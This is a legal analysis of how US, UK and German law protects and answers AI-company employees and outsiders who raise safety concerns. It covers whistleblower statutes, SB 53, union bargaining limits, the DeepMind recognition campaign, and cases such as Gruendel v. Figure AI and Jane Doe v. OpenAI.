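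An employer can hardly punish someone for a report it does not know they made. Anonymity therefore protects employees from retaliation, but it also makes retaliation harder to prove. Section 1102.5 also covers an employer that retaliates because it believes an employee *may* disclose something. That could help Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, who sued the company in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety, and that it dismissed him shortly before he was to give a presentation on the subject to its leadership. If he proves that xAI fired him to prevent the presentation, the fact that he never gave it would not be a defense.

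Dismissal is the clearest kind of adverse action. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers on SB 53, also lists demotion, cuts to pay or hours, harassment and reassignment to undesirable work. Taking away a researcher's access to the models she tests might count too, if she can't do her job without it. A board's failure to answer her safety concerns does not count, because it doesn't change her job.

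The last element is the causal link, where California law favours employees. The trial court in Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes required Lawson to show that PPG's complaint about his performance was a pretext, and he lost. In 2022 the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. An employee need only show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons if the employee had reported nothing. So if the researcher's company dismissed her partly to save money and partly because her letter annoyed the head of testing, it would have to show a high probability that she would have lost her job anyway. SB 53 puts the same burden on developers.

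The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in Murray v. UBS Securities (2024). Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant reports that securities rules required him to write independently. The bank dismissed him, and a jury awarded him about $900,000. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury had not had to find that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer bore him ill will. In February 2025 the appeals court set aside the award again and ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that a report was a contributing factor if it merely "tended to affect" the decision.

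### Reports that stay inside the company

Employees who write to their board have usually told nobody outside the company, and for a long time this left them with less protection. Richard Green inspected parts for airliners at Ralee Engineering. Starting in 1990, he saw the company ship parts that had failed inspection, and he complained to his managers and the company's president, but not to the government. Ralee dismissed him in 1991, blaming a fall in orders. At that time, section 1102.5 protected only people who reported to public agencies.

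Green instead sued for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that judges had developed. In Green v. Ralee Engineering (1998), the California Supreme Court let the claim proceed. It held that federal air-safety regulations expressed a public policy important enough to limit an employer's freedom to fire people, and that Green needed only a reasonable suspicion that Ralee was breaking them. The court did not decide why Ralee had fired him.

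The policy has to benefit the public and appear in a constitution, a statute or a regulation made under one. An employee who objects to a model on purely ethical grounds would have no such law to cite, but the researcher could cite SB 53, which legally requires her company to follow its own framework. She may not need this claim, since California extended section 1102.5 to internal reports in 2014, but employees often bring both claims.

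Federal law protects internal reports less consistently. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, a property company that owns data centres, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had reported to the SEC, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers double back pay. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the act's anti-retaliation provision protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, but Somers had not complained to the Department of Labor within the 180 days that act allows.

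These federal laws would matter to an AI researcher mainly if her company had misled investors about safety. The table shows what protection she would have if she wrote to the board.

| Source of protection | Is a report to the board alone enough? | What the report must concern |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Yes | A suspected breach of any law |
| SB 53 | Yes, for a covered employee | A catastrophic risk or a breach of the act |
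| California's public-policy claim | Yes | A suspected breach of an important policy set out in law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes, but mainly at listed companies | Certain kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules |
| Dodd-Frank Act | No, she must also report to the SEC | A suspected breach of securities law |

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. He sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

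Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes Gruendel's complaint at length. He alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures and no system for reporting incidents. By his account, the chief executive, Brett Adcock, approved a safety plan and later asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel wrote a second plan, but Adcock skipped the meeting about it and didn't reply when Gruendel sent him a shorter version. Gruendel also alleges that managers weakened a safety plan after investors had seen and liked it, and that he warned this could look fraudulent.

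He says that in July 2025 he measured a robot striking with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He messaged Adcock that the robots could cause severe permanent injury, and again got no reply. A malfunctioning robot also punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee.

Figure dismissed him on 2 September, days after his most detailed written warnings, according to the law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). He is suing under sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of the Labor Code and bringing the public-policy claim. Section 98.6 protects employees who complain about working conditions. It creates a presumption of retaliation if the employer acts against them within 90 days of the complaint, though the employer can rebut it.

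If Gruendel's account is accurate, he can probably prove the first three elements. People were working beside the robots, so his warnings concerned workplace safety as well as the safety of future customers, and he put several of them in writing to the people in charge. The dispute is about why Figure dismissed him. He says the company told him it was changing direction, but a spokesperson later told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance. Jurors may distrust an employer whose explanation changes, especially as Figure had given him a $10,000 raise that summer. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post on the suit, dates the accompanying praise to 29 July. But the raise could also help Figure, which could argue that it would hardly have rewarded Gruendel if it had wanted to punish him for complaints he had been making since his first week.

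No court appears to have decided whether any of this happened, and the case does not appear to have settled. Figure calls the allegations "falsehoods". Even if Gruendel proves everything, all three of his claims depend on the dismissal, and the unanswered messages and missed meeting are only background. He could not have brought any of the claims if Figure had kept him on and continued to ignore him.

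### Why employers still have a reason to reply

An employer that has to prove its reasons by clear and convincing evidence needs good records made before the dispute, which are far more persuasive than explanations written afterwards. CEB advises developers to log complaints, investigate them and document what they did, because the documents will be critical if an employee later alleges retaliation. A dated reply to the researcher, describing a second test and its result, would help to show that managers had treated her report as a technical question and not as an attack on them, but it would not protect them if they then dismissed her for making the report.

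Employees whose concerns go unanswered also have a reason to report them outside the company. LawAI notes that an employee who finds the company's monthly update inadequate can do so. Under Digital Realty, anyone with a securities complaint has a reason to contact the SEC before the employer has had a chance to answer. A company can reduce the risk of having to explain itself to the attorney general by responding to the researcher who raised the concern.

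The incentive to investigate is stronger than the incentive to give reasons. CEB also advises lawyers to protect legal privilege over the investigation, which keeps some of their communications out of court. A detailed reply could risk part of that protection, and the employee could use any careless sentence in it as evidence. A cautious lawyer might prefer a letter that thanks the researcher, confirms that the company has looked into her concern and says nothing more. Such a letter would acknowledge her concern and perhaps report an outcome, but it would not tell her why the failed threshold did not matter.

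### An employer that ignores everyone and punishes nobody

If the company keeps the researcher in her job and pays her bonus on time but throws away every report its safety team sends, she has no retaliation claim because it has done nothing to her. Resigning would probably not help either. In Turner v. Anheuser-Busch (1994), an employee resigned some years after complaining of illegal conduct at work. The California Supreme Court held that an employee can treat a resignation as a dismissal only if conditions were so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt forced to leave, and that illegal conduct in the workplace is not enough by itself. In Goold, by contrast, English salesmen who resigned were treated as dismissed because their employer had given them no proper way to pursue a grievance.

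If the researcher used SB 53's channel, she can try to sue for the missing monthly updates, with the difficulties already described. She might also try California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for penalties over many Labor Code violations. The default penalty is only $100 per employee for each pay period, and the company could argue that an update falls within the act's exception for notice requirements. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) adds a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but a private plaintiff can use that law only if she has lost money or property, and the researcher still has her salary.

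Her best remaining option is probably to report to the attorney general, who can seek penalties if the company violates its framework. He does not have to act, but section 1102.5 and SB 53 would protect her for telling him. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, so she could decline to approve the release if approving it would be illegal. The company could then ask someone else to sign. Otherwise, she depends on shareholders suing for breach of the duty of oversight.

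### Dismissal for mishandling confidential information

Suppose instead that the researcher copies her test results to a personal laptop, attaches them to her letter to the board and shows them to a friend at an outside testing organisation. On 12 April the company dismisses her for mishandling confidential information. OpenAI gave a similar reason for dismissing three safety researchers in October 2026. Such a reason can be legitimate, because AI developers have secrets worth stealing, but a company can also use it as a pretext.

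The researcher must show that her letter contributed to the dismissal. The timing helps her. An angry message from the head of testing would also help, as would evidence that colleagues often copied files to their own laptops and kept their jobs. She does not have to prove that she followed every security rule.

The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed an employee who copied and shared the same files but reported nothing. A written policy helps, but earlier dismissals for similar conduct are better evidence. The company's case is also stronger if its security staff noticed the copying before the letter arrived, or found it in a routine check without knowing about the letter. If managers searched her laptop because she had written to the board, she can argue that their reason for dismissing her was not independent of her report. If they found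 the files only after dismissing her, the files cannot have been the reason, though they may reduce what she recovers.

The company could also rely on an exception in section 1102.5 for action against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. Unpublished test results may well be trade secrets. Sending them to the directors should not count as a breach, since the directors are entitled to see them, but showing them to the friend probably does. The laptop is harder to judge. When the online bank BofI sued Charles Erhart, an internal auditor, for taking confidential documents, he argued that he needed them to support his reports to regulators. A judge allowed him to make that argument, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation.

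SB 53 prohibits contracts and policies that prevent the reports it protects, so a confidentiality agreement cannot stop the researcher from making one. Federal trade-secret law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. If she had shown the results to her own lawyer for that purpose, and not to her friend, the company would have had much weaker grounds for dismissing her.

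## When an employer must negotiate

The researcher and her forty colleagues want to meet someone who can delay the release. American law would entitle them to a meeting only if they had a union, and even then the company could refuse to discuss the release date. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers most private employers, requires a company to bargain in good faith with its employees' union about pay, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, but it does not require either side to agree.

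### The American duty to bargain

A union normally gains the right to bargain by winning a majority of the votes cast in a secret ballot of a bargaining unit, a group of employees with enough in common for one union to represent them all. A company can also recognise a union voluntarily if most of the unit supports it. The union then represents everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it, and the company cannot make separate deals with any of them over pay or conditions unless the union allows it. Researchers who negotiated their own very large pay packages might dislike that, although actors' and athletes' unions let stars ask for more than the minimum.

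The company picks its own negotiators, usually managers and lawyers. They must have authority to bargain but do not have to be directors, so having a union does not give employees a right to meet the board.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, can order a company to negotiate but cannot dictate the terms of the contract. H.K. Porter, a manufacturer, refused for years to deduct union dues from its employees' wages. The NLRB found that the company refused only to prevent an agreement, and ordered it to accept the deduction. In H.K. Porter v. NLRB (1970), the Supreme Court overturned that order because the National Labor Relations Act does not allow the agency to impose a contract term on either side.

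An employer must give a union information that is relevant to bargaining, so a union does get something close to an answer. In 1982 the NLRB ordered the manufacturer 3M to tell a union about the substances its members handled, and to bargain over ways to protect the company's trade secrets. A union at the researcher's company could probably demand the maintenance records for a faulty ventilation hood, or figures on the testers' workload. It would struggle to obtain test results about a danger to people outside the company. The company would owe this information to the union, not to the employee who first raised the problem.

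### Why the release date falls outside the duty

In NLRB v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner (1958), the Supreme Court distinguished subjects that employers and unions must bargain over from those they may choose to bargain over. Borg-Warner had refused to sign any contract unless employees could vote on its final offer before a strike. The Court held that the vote was a matter between the union and its members, not a term of employment. The company could propose the clause but could not make the contract depend on it.

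The same rule restricts unions. The signatories' union could propose delaying the release by eight weeks, but if the delay is not a mandatory subject, the company could decline to discuss it and bargain over pay instead. The union would then break the law if it refused to sign a contract without the delay.

First National Maintenance v. NLRB (1981) shows why the release is probably not a mandatory subject of bargaining. First National cleaned nursing homes in New York. After a quarrel over its fee, it ended its contract with a home in Brooklyn and dismissed the 35 or so employees who worked there. Their newly elected union asked for talks, and First National refused. The Supreme Court held that First National did not have to bargain over its decision to end the contract, even though the employees lost their jobs as a result.

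The Court reasoned that some management decisions, including "product type and design", affect employment only indirectly, and that employers can make them alone. Decisions on layoffs and work rules are almost entirely about employment, so employers must bargain over them. When a decision eliminates jobs but depends on whether the business is profitable, an employer must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. Releasing an AI model looks like a decision about a product. It usually doesn't change the testers' jobs, which makes the union's case weaker than the cleaners' was.

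First National still had to bargain over the *effects* of its decision, such as severance pay. Similarly, a union could demand talks about weekend work if the AI company brought its release forward and expected testers to work through the weekend, or about layoffs if the company paused training and cut staff. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group sympathetic to unions, reports in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against job losses. Those agreements cover AI that employers use on their own staff, which is much easier to bring within the duty to bargain than AI that a company sells to others.

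### Acting together without a union

Few AI researchers have a union. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, cites official figures that put union membership in computer and mathematical jobs at 3.7 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent elsewhere. But the 1935 act also protects employees without a union when two or more of them act together over their working conditions, which is called concerted activity. In NLRB v. Washington Aluminum (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven non-union machinists who walked out of a bitterly cold workshop.

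The First Circuit explained in *Transportation Div., et al v. NLRB* (2008) that an employee who brings a group's complaint to management can count as acting in concert with others even if she does so alone. According to JD Supra, the same court later protected a non-union hospital worker who wrote to a local newspaper about understaffing.

This protection covers employees who simply want better working conditions. Unlike the whistleblower claims under California law, it does not depend on a suspected breach of the law or a catastrophic danger. However, it only prevents the employer from punishing them. If no union represents the signatories, the company has no duty to bargain with them or answer their letter.

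### Patients, passengers and staff

The researcher's letter counts as concerted because forty-one people signed it, but it must also concern the signatories' interests as employees. Two NLRB decisions suggest that a letter purely about danger to the public would not meet this requirement.

The NLRB's decision in *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc* (2004), usually known as Waters of Orchard Park, arose from a heatwave at a nursing home near Buffalo, New York. By the afternoon of 4 July 2002, four residents had gone to hospital, and the staff's bottled water was locked in an absent manager's office. Carol Gunnersen, a nurse, dialled the state's patient care hotline and passed the phone to Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant. Reed pretended to be a resident's relative and reported that residents were dehydrated, the staff had no water and she was very hot. The home dismissed Reed and suspended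 Gunnersen.

The NLRB ruled by three votes to two that the act did not protect them. It agreed that they had acted together but found that they had called for the residents' sake, as both had testified. The majority praised them and suggested that they might have a claim under state whistleblower law. One member of the majority, Ronald Meisburg, compared patients' well-being to the goods a factory makes. Factory workers may care a great deal about those goods, he wrote, but the nature of the goods is "certainly not a bargainable subject".

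The two dissenters thought nurses' working conditions could not be separated from the care they give. The facts partly support them, since Reed mentioned the heat and the lack of water for staff in the same call. But the majority would not protect every concerted complaint about patients. It distinguished an earlier case about Misericordia Hospital. The appeal court's opinion on Justia recounts that employees there had formed a committee and written a report on patient care for the hospital's accreditors. Those nurses had complained about staffing levels and how many patients each had to look after, so their own work was part of the complaint.

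In Five Star Transportation (2007), the NLRB had to classify individual letters from school bus drivers in Belchertown, Massachusetts. The drivers had learned that another company, Five Star, had bid nearly $300,000 less than the existing contract to run their routes. Their union urged them to write to the school district, and 15 did. Five Star won the contract, then refused to hire 11 of the drivers solely because of their letters.

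The NLRB protected six of the eleven, whose letters were mainly about pay, benefits and working conditions. It did not protect the other five, whose letters either raised no shared concern about employment or mainly disparaged Five Star. Concern for the children's safety was not enough by itself. The First Circuit upheld the ruling in favour of the six. It also held that a complaint to outsiders must show that it relates to a labour dispute, and must not be "so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue" that it loses protection. That test would matter to the researcher if she wrote to customers or the press, but she wrote to her own board.

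A driver who talks about a dangerous bus can be legally protected if she is one of the people in danger. The NLRB's *Cincinnati, Ohio* describes a driver who told a television reporter that pupils were kicking, pushing and spitting at drivers and that managers had not responded to complaints. Her employer fired her. The NLRB concluded that the firing was illegal, and the case settled just before trial.

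If the researcher's letter asks for a delay only because the model could help someone attack a power station, her position is close to Reed's. If it also complains that four testers had to do the work of ten, it resembles the nurses' complaint at Misericordia. The act would then also protect the colleagues who write billing software, because employees may support one another's complaints. But a sentence about workload may not be enough to protect a letter that is plainly about something else, since the NLRB considered what the drivers' letters were mainly about. The law is also less stable than a court precedent would be, because Orchard Park was decided by one vote and the NLRB often reverses its positions after a new president appoints new members.

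### Supervisors and managers

The act does not cover supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline, promote, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or who can effectively recommend such steps. One of these powers is enough, and the NLRB has counted people as supervisors when they spend only 10 to 15 per cent of their time on supervisory work. The agency does protect supervisors in rare cases. The NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* includes one whom a dental association dismissed for refusing to name employees behind an anonymous complaint.

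The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, who make or carry out the employer's policies with real discretion. In NLRB v. Yeshiva University (1980), it put Yeshiva's full-time professors in this group because they effectively decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. It distinguished them from professionals who only apply their expertise to projects assigned to them.

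AI companies do not publish enough information to show how many researchers these rules exclude. Job titles are little help, because the law depends on what people do, and some developers call almost everyone a "member of technical staff". Someone who runs safety tests and reports the results is probably an ordinary professional employee, whom the act covers. A team leader who decides which tester works on which model may be a supervisor. Directing AI agents does not make someone a supervisor, because the agents are not employees.

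The managerial exclusion is a bigger problem for safety staff. A researcher who writes the company's safety framework, sets its thresholds and effectively decides whether a model passes looks like a Yeshiva professor. She would also be among those best placed to write a convincing letter to the board. The researcher in the example only reports that the model exceeded a threshold, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply to her. If her team leader co-signs, the company could dismiss him without violating this act, though he could still use the whistleblower laws, which also protect supervisors.

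The PRO Act, a bill that the Economic Policy Institute supports, would help people like the team leader. It would remove assigning and directing work from the list of supervisory powers, and would count people as supervisors only if they exercise the remaining powers for most of their working time. It would not make product releases a mandatory subject of bargaining.

### Scott Alexander's case for organising

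In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, urged safety-conscious AI employees to organise if they were not planning to resign. His argument depends more on their bargaining power than on their legal rights.

He argues that companies can defeat many strikes by replacing the strikers, but very few people can do frontier AI research. If a dozen of the best researchers threatened to leave, he says, their employer would want to negotiate whether or not a statute required it. OpenAI's employees had already shown in November 2023 that a threat to leave could bring back a chief executive. But almost all of them joined that threat, and they were threatening to follow a popular boss to a rich competitor. The company might be more willing to lose a dozen people who want to delay a profitable release.

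Alexander therefore thinks that employees can do without an official union. Two people and a name would be enough for concerted activity, and the name could be as mild as "research council". He does not expect AI employees to seek a ballot or voluntary recognition. He is right about what the law protects, but employees who take this route give up the only right they have under American law to make an employer bargain. They would also have to create the council themselves, because the 1935 act prohibits employers from dominating an organisation that deals with them over working conditions. A company that wants a staff council on safety has to be careful about what it lets the council discuss.

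He then claims that many safety issues are also workplace issues. He lists whistleblower protection, the staffing of safety teams, auditing requirements, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. He expects this last issue to attract colleagues who have no particular interest in safety, because it threatens their jobs.

Staffing is the strongest of these examples, given the Misericordia case, and a rule against punishing whistleblowers is plainly a condition of employment. An outside audit of a model is a weaker example because it mostly concerns the product. Automation is a good example where jobs are at stake. In Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB (1964), the Supreme Court required an employer to bargain before it replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers who did the same tasks. A union could make a similar argument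 about replacing researchers with AI agents, but the remedy would also concern jobs. Bargaining might produce severance pay, retraining or a promise of no layoffs, and a company could grant all of that while automating its research as fast as before, leaving an employee's fears for the public unaddressed.

Alexander accepts that some safety demands have no connection with working conditions. He replies that employees can strike over them anyway and lose only their legal protection against dismissal. He thinks a company would rarely dismiss them, because it would lose people worth tens of millions of dollars and receive terrible publicity. There is some evidence against this. In 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees who had protested against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).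 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, though it gave a different reason. Both cases involved few people, and neither shows what a company would do if most of a research team stopped work.

American law also treats a full strike differently from a selective one. It generally does not protect employees who refuse particular tasks while staying at work and collecting their pay. Alexander imagines OpenAI researchers refusing to build a type of model that is harder to monitor. If they kept working on their other projects, the company could probably discipline them, even if the refusal were about working conditions.

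Alexander's boldest suggestion is that OpenAI's employees could refuse to build the risky model if Anthropic's employees promised to refuse as well, so that neither company would need to fear the other. Competing developers that agreed to slow down might violate antitrust law, but unions are partly exempt from it. He acknowledges that the legality of such a deal could be borderline, especially if the two chief executives had quietly arranged it. The Supreme Court's decision in United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965) supports his caution, because it held that a union loses its exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on others. He would still welcome borderline cases, since he expects the technology to move faster than the courts.

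He also thinks organised employees could help executives whom they trust. A company's promise to slow down is more credible if people inside the company would make trouble over a breach. He wants employees to hurry, because automation could start to erode researchers' bargaining power as early as 2027.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff started as an informal project among AI workers. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026, the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Irish Times reports that it aims to help employees collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Alexander writes that it supports interested employees and is looking into other ways of organising. No company has to meet with it because no bargaining unit has chosen it, but two employees who discuss its advice about their working conditions are still protected.

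### German complaints and works councils

German law entitles an individual employee to a reply without a union. Under section 84 of the Works Constitution Act, any employee who feels that the employer or a colleague has disadvantaged her, treated her unfairly or otherwise adversely affected her can complain to the responsible person in the company. The employer must tell her how it has dealt with the complaint and fix the problem if it finds the complaint justified. It may not penalise her for complaining. The section does not mention reasons, so under the grades used earlier, it requires an outcome. The employer owes that outcome to the employee, who can go to a labour court if she does not receive it.

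Under section 85, she can take the complaint to the works council instead. Employees elect this body, which is separate from any union, in workplaces with at least five permanent staff. If the council finds her complaint justified, it must press the employer for a remedy. If the council and the employer disagree about whether it is justified, the council can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision replaces an agreement between them. This goes further than the American duty to bargain, under which nobody can impose a result.

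Two limits reduce its value for AI safety. The committee cannot make a binding decision on a complaint about a legal entitlement, which only the courts can decide. The employee must also complain about something that affects her personally. A tester in Munich would be entitled to an answer if she complained that her manager had deleted her results or given her three days for three weeks' work. If she complained that the model endangered strangers, her employer could reply that the section did not apply. She might do better under the Whistleblower Directive, which requires feedback on a breach of the AI Act regardless of whom it endangers. The Works Constitution Act also excludes senior executives, so the head of testing could not use either section.

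### The vote at Google DeepMind

Employees at the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are seeking the right to negotiate. A DeepMind developer told The National that hundreds of colleagues had signed petitions about military uses of their work, that management had ignored the petitions, and that the communications team had given "non-answers" to questions at staff meetings. The developer hoped a union would give employees a formal way to raise these concerns.

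In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. Only union members took part, though some headlines described this as a vote to unionise. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage. The Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representing at least 1,000 employees.

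Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the workers' demands. They wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, to restore an abandoned commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, to create an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google had recently agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models for classified work, over the objections of more than 600 employees.

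On 19 May the company refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through the conciliation service Acas, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters reported that this opened a window of 20 working days, which the parties could extend. If such talks fail, a union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can require an employer to recognise the union. The committee first decides whether to accept the application, then settles which employees belong to the bargaining unit if the parties cannot agree, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). A ballot often follows.

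Steinhorn reported on 1 December 2026 that DeepMind's employees would vote soon and that the unit had 1,200 people. The union needs more votes for recognition than against. The 98 per cent result in May is a poor guide to how the whole office will vote. At the British offices of the video game developer Rockstar, 75.3 per cent voted against recognition in November on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to LBC's *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal*.

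Winning recognition would not by itself force Google to discuss the military contracts. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits unions' influence to subjects like working conditions. When recognition is compulsory, the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 requires the employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree on something wider. Google seems to have had this limit in mind from the start. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson described the unions' request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", which left out everything on the employees' own list. Steinhorn reports that the company still argues that employees cannot negotiate over which contracts or technologies they work on.

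That is probably right about what Google *must* discuss. The table compares the British default with the American duty as it would apply if the same employees had a certified union in California.

| Demand | Must Google bargain under the British default? | Would it have to in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| End military use of its AI by Israel and the US | No | No, this is a choice of customers |
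| Restore the commitment on weapons and surveillance | No | Probably not |
| Create an independent ethics body | No | Probably not, unless it dealt with staff discipline or assignments |
| Let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds | No | Probably yes, as a rule about assignments and discipline |

The right to refuse is the demand most closely connected with employment. It also affects whether the employees could lawfully take industrial action. Some have considered a "research strike", in which they would stop work that significantly improves products such as Google's Gemini models. British law protects a union from being sued over industrial action only if the action concerns a trade dispute, which must be mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work.

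In BBC v. Hearn (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC's satellite transmission of the FA Cup final to keep it from reaching apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested it might have been if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. DeepMind's employees are asking for roughly that kind of term. Later judges were warier and said a union cannot turn a political dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a contract term that reflects its position. The employees would have a better case if they wanted the right to refuse for themselves, and not only as a way to end the contracts.

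Google can negotiate over more than the law requires, and it may have practical reasons to do so. Researchers are hard to replace, and the employees who spoke to Steinhorn thought that bad publicity had made the company more cautious. After Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind and published a contract clause that barred researchers for life from criticising the company, it began looking at changing the clause. There was no recognised union, and the clause was outside the three subjects on which British law could have made the company bargain.

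## Complaints from shareholders and the public

The users' group in the example sent the board the same facts as the researcher, but its members do not work at the company and cannot use SB 53's reporting channel. American company law gives them no right to a reply either, because directors owe them no fiduciary duties.

Stock exchange rules add little. A company listed on the New York Stock Exchange must publish a way for any interested party, including people who own no shares, to write to its non-executive directors. The rule does not require anyone to reply. Alphabet and Microsoft are listed on Nasdaq, which has no equivalent rule.

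### How an unanswered letter can matter in court

If someone is later hurt, a letter that the board was free to ignore can become evidence against the company. A negligence claim depends on what harm the company could have foreseen, and a dated letter describing the danger helps the plaintiff show what the company knew or should have known.

In product liability, the letter's value depends on the claim. California holds manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was known or knowable when they sold the product, so a letter sent before the sale is useful evidence. The letter is less useful for a claim that the design itself was defective, because that claim does not depend on what the manufacturer knew.

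Who received the warning also matters. A California jury can award punitive damages against a company for conscious disregard of people's safety, but only if an officer, director or managing agent showed that disregard. A letter that the directors read makes this much easier to prove, while a complaint that never gets past the help desk may not be enough.

Directors can be personally liable to an outsider. In Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association (1986), a woman whose home in a Los Angeles condominium complex had been burgled asked for better outdoor lighting. When nothing happened, she installed her own lights, and the board ordered her to remove them. Soon after she switched them off, an intruder attacked and robbed her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors individually. It held that directors can be liable if they knew or should have known of a hazard under their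 control and negligently failed to act, and if an ordinarily prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently. The business judgment rule did not protect them from a claim by someone they had injured.

An AI company's directors are further removed from the harm than the condominium board in Frances T. was. The board controlled the lighting outside the plaintiff's home, whereas a criminal who uses a model to attack a power station makes his own choices, and American courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime. A warning shows that the company knew of a danger, but does not create a duty of care where the law recognises none. The plaintiff in Frances T. also sued the directors over the lighting and the attack, not over their failure to answer a letter.

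### Jane Doe's notice to OpenAI

Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco in April 2026, relies heavily on earlier warnings and gives only the plaintiff's side. She alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account the next day and apologised to him.

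On 13 November the woman emailed OpenAI's support and trust and safety addresses. She named the man, called her message a formal notice, asked the company to ban him permanently and offered to discuss it immediately. The next day someone from support replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. She says that she heard nothing more and that OpenAI did not restrict the account. According to the complaint, the man went on to threaten her and was arrested in January 2026 on charges of assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats.

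OpenAI acknowledged her notice but did not tell her the outcome. None of her six claims is for that failure to answer. She argues that OpenAI was negligent because it failed to investigate after her notice, and that it kept supplying a dangerous product to someone it knew was likely to misuse it. She also cites the notice to support her request for punitive damages. She may find it hard to show that anyone senior enough knew about the notice, because she sent it to support staff and not to the directors.

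Her evidence about the warnings looks stronger than her evidence about the chats. The complaint quotes OpenAI's emails, some of which she has because the man copied her on them. She has not had direct access to his ChatGPT conversations, so she relies on the reports he sent and his own descriptions. OpenAI had not publicly responded when the suit was first reported, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*.

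The reply could hurt OpenAI because it suggests that someone read her message and understood how serious it was, whereas an automatic receipt would have proved only that the message arrived. A company's lawyers might conclude that support staff should write less, but investigating the report would be a better defence.

### Putting a proposal to other shareholders

SEC Rule 14a-8 lets a qualifying shareholder in a listed American company add a proposal of up to 500 words to the company's proxy statement, at the company's expense. The company sends this statement to shareholders before each annual meeting to explain what they will vote on, along with a card for voting without attending. To qualify, a shareholder must have held voting shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Shareholders cannot pool their holdings to reach these amounts.

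The company may leave out a proposal that arrives late, concerns a personal grievance or the company's ordinary business, or has already been substantially carried out. A request to delay one model by eight weeks would probably count as ordinary business. A request for a report on how the board oversees AI risk has a better chance of being included, because it raises a broader question of policy. In January 2024, SEC staff refused to let Apple and Disney use the ordinary business exception to exclude proposals for reports on their use of AI.

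If a company decides to exclude a shareholder proposal, it must give its reasons and notify the SEC and the shareholder 80 calendar days before filing its proxy materials, as Patomak Global Partners' *A New Chapter for Shareholder Proposals* explains.

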